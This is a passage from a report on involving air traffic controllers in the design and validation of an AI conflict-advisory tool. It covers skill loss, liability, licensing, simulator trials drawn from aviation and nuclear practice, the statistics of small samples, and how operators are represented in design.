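Evidence on longer-term skill loss comes mainly from other professions. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they got used to automation, but the result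 is worrying for air traffic control because nearly all the work is mental.

The clearest figures on how AI advice affects people's skills come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other colonoscopies. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so AI did not necessarily cause the drop. But the periods were only months apart, which suggests that yearly refresher training could be too infrequent.

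Some well-known accidents and failures are weaker evidence than they seem. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* links the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 to declining skills. But the passage it quotes from the accident report attributes the accident to the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude, so it doesn't show that the pilots had lost a skill they once had. IFATCA also cites the failure of the UK's flight-plan system in August 2023, when controllers had to enter data by hand and could handle only 15 percent of normal traffic. Manual entry would have been slow even for fully practised controllers, so the case is a better argument for limiting traffic after a failure than for refresher courses.

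No long-term study appears to have tracked controllers' manual skills before and after they began using AI advice. IFATCA's professional and legal committee planned a paper on the loss of controllers' skills for 2026 but did not complete it, according to the *Professional and Legal Committee (PLC) Chair Report* (Field, 2026). The committee may take up the paper again next year, along with a review of refresher training.

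IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) proposed that controllers practise handling automation failures and using fallback procedures at least once a year. A two-hour session would take about 0.13% of a controller's time if they work 1,500 hours a year. The provider could find a better interval by testing some controllers without the tool after three months, some after six and some after twelve, then scheduling practice before performance drops. In 2025, IFATCA added that if a provider does not offer the necessary training and skills decline, it should reduce traffic after a failure to what controllers can still handle. This would give managers a financial reason to pay for the practice.

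### Who answers for a rejected advisory

Controllers who expect to be blamed for rejecting advice will hesitate to reject it, however good their training. IFATCA's policy is that controllers should not be liable when an automated system's advice leads to a loss of separation. Its 2025 paper raises the opposite case, in which a controller rejects advice that they believe is wrong and the aircraft still come too close. IFATCA expects that the controller would almost certainly be held responsible. If it is right, accepting a doubtful advisory would expose the controller to less blame than rejecting it, and controllers who met the first standard in the table above would be acting against their own interest.

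IFATCA argues that controllers' responsibility should shrink as automation grows and their ability to intervene declines, and that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is clear. The 2026 report proposes dividing responsibility among designers, manufacturers, regulators, providers and operators according to who had control and knowledge. IFATCA acknowledges that these are a federation's positions, not law. They are also in tension, since IFATCA wants the controller to make the final decision but not to answer for accepting bad advice. A more even rule would protect any controller who met the competence standard and made a reasonable decision with the information on the screen, whether or not they accepted the advisory. The standard would then matter in court, which is another reason to write it before the tool arrives.

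### Shorter training and broader licences

Employers have a different interest in training. CANSO's *System-Based ATCO Licensing* (2025), from the service providers' trade body, says the biggest constraint in the current process is the time needed to train a controller and the narrow range of positions a licence covers. A licence carries unit endorsements, which state the sectors a controller may work. If a tool could supply the local knowledge a sector requires, a provider might train people faster or move them between sectors. NATS's *shaping controller validations of the future* (2022) describes controllers qualifying for a type of sector, wherever it is.

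IFAV3, a European research project with NATS among its partners, takes a more cautious approach. In *Beyond rigid endorsements*, Finke and Couto Sayalero write that controllers would still need training and an examination for every sector they work alone. But a provider could create a second kind of endorsement that requires less training and is valid only in certain conditions, such as particular traffic periods or while advanced support tools are running. The project also uses recorded data to match controllers' recent experience with the traffic expected on a shift. Finke and Couto Sayalero report that simulations and workshops confirmed a significant reduction in training effort, but they work for two of the project's partners and don't say how many hours were saved.

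IFATCA adopted a provisional policy against purely system-based licences in 2024, and its *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) proposed making the policy permanent. The main objection is that controllers would lack the local knowledge they need when the system fails. To show how much there is to learn, IFATCA cites Germany, where experienced controllers who move to another group of sectors need three to four months of familiarisation, even in the same room with the same equipment. Employers can cite the same figure for their side, because they hope to shorten that period. IFATCA's 2024 paper also describes the purely system-based licence as hypothetical, and IFAV3's proposal, which keeps the examination for each sector, is considerably milder.

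The two sides disagree about conditional endorsements. IFATCA (2025) argues that the existing definitions contain no exceptions for traffic density or system limitations, so a valid endorsement requires competence in all conditions. Finke and Couto Sayalero say EASA confirmed in consultation that European rules let providers define conditional endorsements, subject to a safety assessment.

Suppose the conflict tool lets a provider cut sector training from four months to two, for controllers who may work only while the tool is running. If the tool fails with 20 aircraft in the sector, their endorsement lapses just as the work becomes hardest, and they can't leave until someone takes over. The provider would need a fully endorsed colleague close enough to do that, or would have to train everyone to pass the third test in the table above. Either would reduce the saving. A provider that wants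 the tool to shorten training should say so at the concept stage, when instructors can still work out which skills the two months must include.

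## Validation: what simulator trials can show and who should take part

During a course, an instructor may switch off the conflict tool to see whether the controller can manage without it. A validation trial may use the same simulator and traffic, but it tests the tool. If several controllers accept an unsafe advisory, the team has to change the tool or restrict its use before it enters service.

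### A real-time simulation, step by step

ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022) describes real-time simulation with people at the controls as the "gold-standard" of validation. The number of participants is often small. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports on a trial of an AI tool in which eight licensed controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked simulated traffic over three days. A trial of the conflict tool on that scale might go like this:

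1. The team writes two scenarios, one with 14 aircraft and one with 18 and a storm. It also decides what result would count as a failure, before anyone can see the results.
2. Eight controllers who work the sector learn to use the tool and practise until their performance stops improving.
3. They form four pairs. Each pair works both scenarios with the tool and both without it, in runs of 45 minutes. Two pairs start with the tool and two without, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions about equally. Changed callsigns make the repeated traffic harder to recognise.
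4. The simulator records every advisory, instruction and distance between aircraft. Observers take notes, and the controllers fill in a questionnaire after each run.
5. In the debriefing, the team replays the moments that went badly or surprised someone, and asks the controllers what they saw and why they acted as they did.

The runs without the tool are the baseline. If controllers intervened late twice while using the tool, the team needs to know whether they would have done so five times without it, or never. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists a baseline in its guideline NUREG-0711 as one way to set a pass mark, along with a fixed requirement, a norm drawn from many earlier systems, and expert judgement. For the conflict tool, five minutes' warning is a fixed requirement, while "no more late interventions than today" needs a baseline.

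Each kind of measurement can mislead in its own way:

| What the team wants to know | How it can find out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sector safe? | Count losses of separation and unsafe advisories that controllers passed on | Serious failures are too rare to count in a few runs |
| Do controllers work well with the tool? | Time each decision and count the instructions | A quick decision may be an unchecked one |
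| How hard is the work? | Ask for ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration (the NASA-TLX questionnaire) | A low score may mean that the controller has stopped checking |
| Do they know what is happening? | Ask about the traffic during the run, or ask for a self-rating afterwards | Questions draw attention to things the controller had missed |
| Would they use it? | Ask them | They may be polite, or hope to influence the decision |

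Self-ratings of awareness are particularly weak. Kovesdi, Mohon and Wilhite (2023), in *Human and Technology Integration Evaluation of Advanced Automation and Data Visualization*, describe a common one, SART, which calculates awareness as understanding − (demand − supply). Demand is the attention the situation required, and supply is the attention the person had available. A controller who has not noticed a third aircraft may feel that they understand the situation perfectly, and so score highly.

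Many operators first encounter the tool in this trial, when each round of changes is already slow. According to ATC Network, a single exercise may take months to plan, run and report before the team can revise the design. If a round takes four months and the first starts a year before entry into service, the team gets at most three rounds, with no time for repairs after the last. The team can still change a warning time, a label, the training course or the traffic limit. But if controllers need advice on levels as well as headings, the team may have to label the data again and train another model.

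### ARTIMATION: three ways to explain a solution

ARTIMATION, a European research project, used a simulator trial to compare ways of explaining advice. Its software solved conflicts with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions and repeatedly selects, alters and combines the better ones. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), tested three displays:

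- The "black box" showed only the chosen routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the aircraft could safely go and red areas where they would come into conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution as a series of pictures, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment at which the controller could act.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied the display for up to a minute. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions. They worked through three conflicts with each display, the first as a warm-up, and the researchers varied the order. Sensors recorded brain activity and the skin's electrical response. The session took no more than two hours.

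The paper's abstract says the 21 participants were 10 experts and 11 students, but the body says 11 experts and 10 students. The body is almost certainly right, because it reports the preferences of 11 out of 11 experts and of ten students. Cocchioni and colleagues also give 11 and 10. They call the 11 "professional" controllers, which slightly overstates their role, since seven were instructors and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training.

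All 11 experts preferred the black box because it was simple and let them decide faster. In the questionnaires, they rated it significantly more acceptable than the other two displays. Six students preferred it too, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Students trusted the advice more than the experts did. The experts tended to compare each solution with their own, and worried that working out a different one would take too long or make them lose track of the traffic. Some participants pointed out that the heat map could hide information on the radar screen. They saw more use for detailed explanations in training, where nobody has to decide quickly.

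On one brain measurement, the experts' immediate reaction to the storyboard appeared more favourable than their reaction to the black box. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088), so it is a poor reason to discount what all 11 experts said.

The trial had no runs without advice, so it cannot show that any of the displays improves on current tools. Its "work performance" scores were the participants' own estimates of how much the tool would help. Participants solved one conflict at a time rather than running a whole sector. Nearly all the averages in the results tables are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that they cover nine people. Neither group had nine members, so the tables need some caution.

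According to CORDIS, the project recruited participants through the researchers' contacts and from staff and students at ENAC, where CODA later held its workshops. Several of the researchers work at ENAC, so some participants may have been judging the work of colleagues or teachers. This probably makes the experts' verdict more believable, since polite participants would have favoured the elaborate explanations the project set out to develop.

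The sessions ran from July to October 2022, late in a two-year project. Many participants said they would want such a tool only on demand, mainly for complex conflicts or heavy workload. CODA's controllers asked for much the same thing while its designers were still working on the prototype.

### Project Bluebird: an exam for trainees, applied to AI agents

Carvell and colleagues graded Bluebird's agents, Hawk and Falcon, by adapting the exam that NATS gives trainees at the end of a five-month basic course.

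The course has 39 objectives that instructors assess in the simulator. The controllers and instructors who adapted the course for machines kept most of the objectives on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. They left out radio communication and "human factors", which includes a student's attitude to training. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises, but the developers hid the exam exercises from them, as the college does with its students.

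Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded each competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report with the evidence. A certified assessor then read the reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There was no fixed pass mark. An assessor may excuse a small isolated error but not a pattern of them, and a candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

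Neither agent passed. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination and Hawk in none of the four areas. By August, Hawk was unsatisfactory only in safety, where it had the same weakness as Falcon. The assessor noted that Hawk kept aircraft separated throughout, but gave one unsafe clearance and failed six times to ensure that they would stay separated.

In January, the assessor found that Hawk's plans were short-term and not always fully developed, so the developers made it identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. Its planning grade then improved. However, the paper describes only three exam exercises, so the August test probably reused them. By then, the developers had read detailed comments on how Hawk had handled that traffic, so some of the improvement might not carry over to new exercises.

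Instructors at the college had also commented on Hawk's practice runs and helped shape its rules. The paper does not make clear whether any of them later graded Hawk. A separate assessor makes the final decision, which reduces the risk of bias, but the assessor still relies on the instructors' reports.

Even if the agents had passed, they would only have matched a student at the end of a first course, well short of a licensed controller. And because the agents worked alone, the exam could not test whether a controller would notice their mistakes in time. Bluebird could study this with the interface described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, which lets qualified controllers watch an agent, question it, take over and replay the run.

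### Nuclear practice: integrated system validation

A nuclear control room has to pass a broader test called integrated system validation. O'Hara (2021) defines it as using performance-based tests to evaluate whether hardware, software and people together meet the requirements and support safe operation. In NRC's *Integrated System Validation*, whether the results justify a prediction about the real plant depends on four kinds of validity, which concern how well the test represents the system, how well the measures represent performance, how sound the test design is, and whether the statistics support the conclusion.

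NUREG-0711 sets out detailed criteria for validation. Its third revision dates from 2012, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to it for the regulator's review procedures. The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including lighting, noise and delays in the data. Participants should resemble the people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, and the sample should not consist of the best crews. The tests should cover minimum staffing and shift changes as well as normal conditions. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the designers have to resolve the problem before the company accepts the design.

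The company must also record the limits of the test. For example, the NRC notes that a simulator may lack the conflict between safety and productivity. A crew in a real plant knows that a shutdown costs the owner money, but it loses nothing by shutting down a simulated reactor.

Few companies would want to discover a serious problem at this point, so some hold smaller trials first. Kovesdi and colleagues describe the sequence for a US plant that is replacing old safety controls with digital ones. The upgrade does not involve machine learning, but the same stages would suit an AI tool:

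| Stage | What operators worked with | What the team looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Static pictures of a few screens, in nine scenarios | Information that operators would need |
| Conceptual verification | More screens, which operators could move between while thinking aloud | Steps needed for each critical action, and a first estimate of the time |
| Preliminary validation | A nearly complete control room simulator | Whether crews could carry out these actions in the time available |
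| Integrated system validation | The complete design | Whether the design passes |

The second stage led to several improvements in the screens and procedures before the team had paid for a complete simulation. The third stage took place in the week of 20 February 2023, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report*. The team timed the crews' actions and compared the results with the earlier estimates. It distinguished events that are immediately obvious, such as a loss of outside power, from those that need some diagnosis, such as a leak of unknown size.

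After each scenario, the operators rated workload and awareness. The team used these ratings to start a discussion about whether a difficulty came from the screens, the procedure, the training, the scenario or the simulator itself. There were too few ratings for a statistical analysis, and the team did not use them to pass or fail the design. Discussing causes is a sensible use of a small sample, since a bad score caused by an unfamiliar simulator does not justify redesigning a screen.

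A larger experiment shows how much the participants and the instructions can affect a comparison between interfaces. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three emergencies. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth had an AI system that suggested what to do.

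The group with unsorted alarms reacted more slowly and often found the critical alarm by trial and error. In the AI group, many people ignored the suggestions and followed the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. A team that compared only the groups' average scores could have missed all of this.

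The trial also exposed a design fault. The buttons for closing a window and for an emergency shutdown were both blue, and one participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window. The researchers had already corrected the design after an earlier usability test, and they apparently kept changing it during the trial, for example by adding a button to acknowledge the AI's suggestions. Changing an interface during a trial is a good way to improve it, but it makes comparisons between groups less reliable because people in the same group may have used different versions.

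Most of the participants were master's students in chemical engineering with one hour of training. Experienced operators might have ignored the AI even more often, as we would expect from ARTIMATION's experts, or they might have noticed sooner when it was useful.

### How little a clean record proves

The 14 percent limit for 20 successful takeovers also applies to 20 trial runs in which nothing dangerous happens. A general formula shows how many runs a stricter limit would take. Let p be the true chance of a failure in one run. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

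(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Simulator time, at half an hour a run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 10 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours |

The trials in the last row would take 250 days at six hours a day, or about two full working years of controllers' time with two controllers at the desk. The result would still fall far short of what a service provider needs, because one failure in 1,000 runs is one every 500 hours, or about one a month in a sector that is open 16 hours a day.

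The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. If four crews do five runs each, a crew that checks advisories carelessly will probably do so in all five. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs by the same crew, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The 20 runs are then equivalent to fewer than seven independent runs, and the upper limit rises to about 36 percent.

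A simulator can run many more exercises without a human controller. Bluebird's simulator runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so it could run 3,000 half-hour exercises in 30 hours. A team could test the conflict tool's advisories this way and find the traffic patterns that cause trouble. But the team would have to replace the controller with a program, and the result would largely depend on the assumptions built into it about when people notice a bad advisory.

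A small trial is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a confusing label misleads one controller in four, a trial with eight controllers has a 90 percent (1 − 0.75⁸) chance of catching it. If the label misleads one in 100, the chance is only 8 percent. The team can also learn more from each run by measuring margins, such as how much time a crew had left after a critical action. Finishing with two seconds to spare is a success, but it should worry the designers more than finishing with two minutes to spare.

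Nuclear specialists have not settled how to draw conclusions from so few crews. Papers from a workshop of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) discuss whether inferential statistics, which generalise from a sample to a wider population, are meaningful at all in control-room validation, and what could replace them. NUREG-0711 calls for the statistical and logical basis of the conclusion, a comparison of measures that ought to agree, and an allowance for more variable performance in the real plant. These precautions are reasonable but leave much to judgement.

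### Why the designers' operators should not be the test group

Controllers who have worked on the conflict tool for two years are poorly suited to a trial of it, just as they are to a hazard session. They know why the advisory appears in the corner of the screen, so they look there. They remember which traffic the model handles badly and may avoid it without thinking. They may also want the tool to succeed because they have given many days to it.

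The NRC therefore wants nobody on the validation team who has ever been part of the design team, though both teams may work for the same company. It also wants the operators who take part in the tests to come from outside the design organisation and to have had no part in earlier evaluations. In the digital upgrade that Kovesdi and colleagues describe, one group of operators helped to design the new screens and another group tried them. But the second group appears to have served in more than one stage, so the NRC's guideline would exclude its members from the final validation.

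Newcomers can be biased too. The NRC warns that participants may try to influence the outcome, give the testers what they seem to want, guess how the results should differ between conditions, or work harder because somebody is watching. A controller who expects colleagues to lose their jobs because of the tool has a reason to make it look bad. Setting the pass marks in advance and relying on recorded times and distances helps limit bias in either direction. None of the trials described here measured the size of the bias, so the case for separate groups is based more on reasoning than on data.

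For the conflict tool, using different controllers for the design and the trial would add fairly few working days. Suppose six controllers help with the design and eight others take part in the trial. Each of the eight needs a day's training that the design group could have skipped, which adds eight controller-days. The six can still help with a pilot test, a rehearsal that checks the scenarios and recordings. NUREG-0711 recommends running a pilot test with participants who will not take part in the real trial.

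The number of available controllers is a harder limit. If 30 controllers hold a licence for the sector, six work on the design, three attend hazard sessions and eight take part in the trial, 13 are left. A second trial after a major change would reduce that to five. A small centre would run out sooner. It could bring in controllers from a neighbouring sector, after teaching them the airspace, or use some earlier participants again and report their results separately. If the returning controllers do much better than the newcomers, the team will know that either the tool takes longer to learn than the course allows or familiarity with the tool is hiding its faults.

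The design group should not choose all the scenarios either, because it will tend to pick situations it has already thought about. A controller from outside the project could add two or three without telling the developers. After the team has recorded the results, the original six are probably the best people to help explain them and work out a remedy.

### From paper to live traffic

Validation does not have to wait for the finished product. Idaho National Laboratory argues that projects can apply it throughout the design, though Boring, in *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, notes that no standard process exists for deciding what counts as satisfactory interaction with a new system, especially early on. For the conflict tool, a reasonable sequence would be:

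| Test | Who takes part | What it can reveal | What the team can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper prototype | Two or three controllers from the design group, for an hour | Missing information, or a tool that solves the wrong problem | Almost everything |
| Part-task trial | Six controllers who each judge 40 recorded advisories | How long a decision takes and which bad advice gets through | The model's goal, its data and the display |
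| Full simulation | Eight new controllers, for three days | Workload, teamwork and recovery from failures | Settings, procedures and traffic limits |
| Silent running | Nobody at the live desk; a few controllers review the results | Faults that appear only with real traffic and data | Settings, or the model if there is time to repeat the tests |
| Monitoring in service | Everyone who uses the tool | Rare faults and changing habits | Restrictions, updates or withdrawal |

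The part-task trial is easy to skip, but it probably reveals the most for the time it takes. If six controllers each spend two minutes on each of 40 advisories, the trial takes eight hours of controller time in total. If all six accept the same advisory and it would cause a conflict with a third aircraft, the team has found a serious problem without booking the simulator.

In silent running, the tool receives live data, but the controllers on duty do not see its advisories. In a sector with 30 conflicts a day, the tool would propose solutions to 3,000 conflicts in 100 days. Software can check each proposal for conflicts with other aircraft, and controllers can judge a random sample of 300 in about ten hours, at two minutes each. If none of the 3,000 turns out to be unsafe, the rate of unsafe advice is probably below about 0.1 percent in similar traffic. That estimate may not apply to thunderstorms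 if all 100 days were in winter, because the record would contain few of them.

Silent running cannot show how controllers would react to the advice. It also cannot fully show whether the advice would have worked, because the controller on duty resolves the conflict another way and the traffic then develops differently. The team has to simulate what would have happened if the controller had followed the advice.

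Showing the advisories on a screen in another room keeps controllers from acting on them during the trial. A spare screen in the control room would let controllers get used to the advisories, and the NRC lists familiarity as the advantage of installing new displays that do not yet work beside the old ones. It also warns that these displays add clutter and that people may use them by mistake. The risk of mistaken use is greater with an advisory tool because a controller can act on advice after a single glance, which would turn the trial into live use that nobody had approved.

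When the tool enters service, the provider can keep the old conflict display available for a while. According to the NRC, people often prefer familiar equipment under stress. But the two systems may give different results, and if the two controllers in a sector each trust a different one, they may make incompatible plans.

Testing has to continue once a tool is in use. The last review element in NUREG-0711, as listed on the standards site EverySpec, is monitoring human performance. According to ATC Network, AI tools need checks in live operation on whether their models still perform as expected, but the usual European validation method did not explicitly cover deployment. For the conflict tool, the provider could record how often controllers accept an advisory, how long they take and how many accepted advisories a reviewer later judges to be poor.

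If the share of advisories that controllers accept rises from 80 to 98 percent in a year, they may have learned to trust a good tool, or they may have stopped checking it. If their average decision time also fell from 20 seconds to three, that would suggest they had stopped checking, particularly if they also accepted more of the poor advisories. Before the tool enters service, the provider should decide what figures would make it restrict the tool or switch it off. When engineers retrain the model, the new version should go through silent running before controllers see its advice.

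## Who represents operators, with what authority, and what the rules require

The conflict tool's project needs controllers for its design group, hazard sessions and trials. If the service provider employs 300 controllers, perhaps 20 will represent the rest. The provider can set up a rotating panel of working controllers, lend a controller to the developer (a secondment), ask a union or professional association to send someone, or hire former controllers. Nobody appears to have studied how these arrangements compare, so the case for each rests on how individual projects went and on the incentives it creates.

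### Four kinds of representative

| Representative | What they know | Whom they answer to | How the arrangement tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating panel of working controllers | Today's traffic, tools and workarounds | Their managers and, informally, their colleagues | Enthusiasts volunteer, and newcomers reopen old decisions |
| Controller seconded to the developer | The job and, increasingly, the model's limits | Whoever writes their appraisal | They start to defend the design |
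| Union or association representative | Complaints from many control rooms, and agreements on jobs and hours | Their members | Bargaining over jobs gets mixed up with advice on the design |
| Former controller | The job as it was when they left | The company or agency that pays them | Their knowledge goes out of date |

Controllers who volunteer for design work tend to be keener on technology than their colleagues, which can distort a panel. Suppose a centre has 200 controllers, 50 of them keen on new tools. If 40 percent of the keen controllers and 10 percent of the others volunteer, the provider can choose from 20 enthusiasts and 15 others. A panel of six will then contain three or four enthusiasts on average, when one or two would be representative. The provider could instead draw names by lot from each watch and let people decline. Refusals would still skew the panel, but the provider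 would know how many people had declined.

Replacing two of the panel's six members every six months keeps its knowledge fresh and always leaves four members who remember the last decisions. But over two years, 12 controllers serve on the panel instead of six, and none of them should take part in the final trial. In a sector with 30 licensed controllers, rotation would leave seven for any later trial instead of 13.

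A controller seconded to the developer can answer in a minute a question that would otherwise wait a month for the next panel meeting. But someone who shares an office, a deadline and a manager with the developers will gradually come to see the tool as they do. A full-time secondee may also lose the right to work their sector, because EU rules require controllers to work a minimum number of hours to keep it. Spending only two days a week with the developer would reduce both problems, especially if the service provider continues to write the secondee's appraisal. The developer should not treat the secondee's agreement as the controllers' approval.

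Union representatives have a mandate the others lack, because members can vote them out. The FAA's experience suggests the terms of their involvement matter more than their presence. STARS ran into trouble even though a union member had led its requirements group. DSR had written agreements with the union and went much better, though it also needed less new software.

Associations depend on volunteers too. IFATCA's working group on AI listed nine members in its 2026 report, and IFATCA describes the active membership as mainly European. After 52 meetings, these members know the subject well, but they can't know every sector. A union representative may also have to consider jobs. A union that expects the conflict tool to halve the number of controllers per sector has a reason to withhold approval of a good display until it gets a promise on staffing, or to accept a poor display in return for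 that promise.

Former controllers are the easiest to recruit because nobody has to cover their shifts. They are a good choice to draft scenarios or stand in for the AI in a Wizard of Oz prototype session, provided a working controller checks the details, but a poor choice to decide how much warning a busy controller needs today.

A sensible mix for the conflict tool would be a panel chosen partly by lot, one part-time secondee to answer daily questions, and former controllers to do the preparatory work. A union representative would see the same documents as the panel but negotiate about jobs in separate meetings.

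### Three decades of operator involvement at a Finnish nuclear plant

*User involvement in design of a safety-critical operating panel system* (2022) examines a case at a nuclear power plant that extends over three decades. Most development projects last a few years, so they reveal little about what happens when an organisation consults its operators repeatedly. The plant's operators took part in designing the interface they use for safety-critical operations. Stricter safety regulations and new technology led to repeated changes in the interface. Operators commented on the changes and helped to introduce them, and their growing expertise made them better at both.

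Controllers at their first design workshop have to learn what engineers can change, how to describe a problem without prescribing the remedy, and which objections the team has already answered. If a provider dissolves its panel after every project, each new panel has to learn all this again. Keeping a few experienced members for the next project would reduce this learning, as long as other controllers test the resulting design.

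Air traffic control has had similar difficulties to those at the plant. Designers and operators mostly met late in the design process, to discuss mock-ups and prototypes. Their discussions were often not rigorous or deep enough to help them understand the work as a whole, question that understanding and develop a vision of future work. A mock-up gives people something concrete to discuss, but it also narrows the discussion. An operator looking at a model of a panel will probably comment on the position of a switch before asking whether the action it controls should be automatic.

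Thirty years of practice therefore did not, by itself, bring operators in earlier, which suggests that early involvement needs to be written into the project plan even where operators and designers know each other well. The study covers a single interface and includes no comparable plant without operator involvement, so it cannot show how much safer or easier to use the operators made the interface.

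### Opinions and measurements

In its white paper on human factors, EUROCONTROL recommends designing from objective criteria rather than user opinions, which it considers too changeable. Controllers' shifting preferences in the AAS programme support this view. EUROCONTROL still wants designers to pay attention to opinions, but as symptoms of a need that specialists have yet to identify.

In one of its examples, controllers complained that distant conversations were easier to understand than the colleagues next to them, with whom they had to coordinate. Engineers usually design a room's acoustics around loudness and reverberation, the time a sound takes to die away, but neither measure accounted for this complaint. While planning a new control room, specialists found a better one, the speech transmission index, which measures how intelligible speech is. Controllers explained who needed to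 talk to whom and helped define which desks would be in use at busy and quiet times. The team then simulated which positions could hear which and identified places where the acoustics needed work. EUROCONTROL does not report whether controllers could hear their neighbours better afterwards.

The example supports measurement, but it also shows that an objective criterion can be the wrong one. Reverberation time was such a criterion, and the specialists looked for another because controllers had complained.

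EUROCONTROL also warns against relying on controllers' acceptance. It argues that people choose the apps they enjoy, whereas controllers need equipment that is safe, reliable and productive. This is a good argument for a radar screen, which controllers have to use, but a weaker one for an advisory tool, which they can ignore. Controllers at Semmerzake usually kept the conflict alert switched off, and it can't improve safety while it is off, however well it performs in tests.

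The project can decide in advance what to do if operators prefer a design that they perform worse with. Suppose controllers would rather see advisories next to the aircraft symbol than in a list at the edge of the screen. If they catch 95 percent of unsafe advisories with either design, the team can follow their preference. If they catch 95 percent with the list but only 85 percent with the design they prefer, the team should reject that design but find out what the controllers disliked about the list. Perhaps the list made them look away from the traffic for too long, in which case a third design might solve both problems.

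### Who decides who is in control

IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025) calls for everyone involved to discuss, during design and integration, whether the AI or the controller is in control. IFATCA's guidance for member associations, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), says that designers and operators need to design new technology with the goals of the whole system in mind. In 2026, IFATCA added that AI should give controllers information and leave strategy and final decisions to them and their supervisors.

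A simulator trial can show that controllers veto 90 percent of bad automatic actions in time, but it cannot settle whether that is an acceptable risk or who should be responsible for the other 10 percent. The people who bear the consequences of those decisions have a reasonable claim to take part in them.

EUROCONTROL's approach is compatible with much of this. It recommends that projects ask what problem they are trying to solve before choosing a technology, and it expects this question to lead inevitably to involving operators. EUROCONTROL and IFATCA disagree mainly about who belongs on the design team. EUROCONTROL's "joint design team" consists mostly of engineers and human factors specialists, who translate what users tell them into design criteria. IFATCA wants operators to be among the designers. Translating users' input works well for setting an alert's contrast, but less well for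 dividing work between controller and tool, because the specialist would then be settling a question of authority on the controllers' behalf.

Sharing decisions could also weaken IFATCA's position on liability. The federation argues that controllers cannot reasonably carry full responsibility for automation whose design they cannot influence. An employer might reply that controllers who helped choose the design should share the blame for its faults. This would be unfair to a controller on duty who never attended a workshop, and would discourage others from attending. A written agreement should therefore state that taking part in the design does not make anyone liable for it.

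In October 2018, European air traffic management employers and unions adopted a voluntary process for handling major changes at work, including new technology (ATCEUC, CANSO and ETF, *Change Management in the ATM Industry*, 2018). Senior managers inform and consult staff representatives about the strategy and timetable. A separate group of managers and union representatives can then examine the effects on staff numbers, rosters, earnings, retraining and family circumstances, and negotiate solutions. Another group can address safety. Both sides sign any agreement they reach.

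Separate groups for design and job negotiations make it easier for controllers to give frank advice on a display without affecting the negotiations. The separation can't be complete, though, because the number of jobs is part of the design if the conflict tool is meant to let one controller do the work of two.

ATCEUC, CANSO and ETF recommend early engagement, but they leave strategy and targets to senior managers, who involve others in the implementation after making the key decisions. They also state that consulting staff representatives does not mean accepting their proposals. A provider could therefore follow the whole process after deciding to have one controller per sector, which is the decision IFATCA most wants to discuss.

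The employers' position may be changing. *Co-designing Change for Future Skies* (Stanley and Garcia, 2026) reports that CANSO and the Global ATC Alliance are preparing new guidance on managing change and have invited IFATCA and two other staff federations to contribute. Stanley and Garcia describe early and continuous involvement of operational and technical staff as central to the draft, which was due for completion later in 2026. Stanley chairs the drafting group and Garcia works for CANSO, so their article is good evidence of the group's intentions, but it does not commit any employer.

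For the conflict tool, the three approaches could apply to different questions:

| Question | Who should settle it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem should the tool solve? | Managers and controllers together | Discuss current difficulties before choosing the technology |
| Which decisions may the tool make? | Managers, controllers and their representatives, within the regulator's limits | Agree at the concept stage and record the reasons |
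| Do controllers notice and understand the advice? | Human factors specialists | Measure performance, and investigate complaints |
| What happens to jobs, rosters and pay? | Employer and unions | Negotiate, starting before the business case is final |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Rules can require an organisation to inform operators, to consult them, to produce human factors evidence that people can use the system, or to design it with them. Informing operators only means telling them about a decision, and a developer can produce the evidence by testing operators without asking their opinion.

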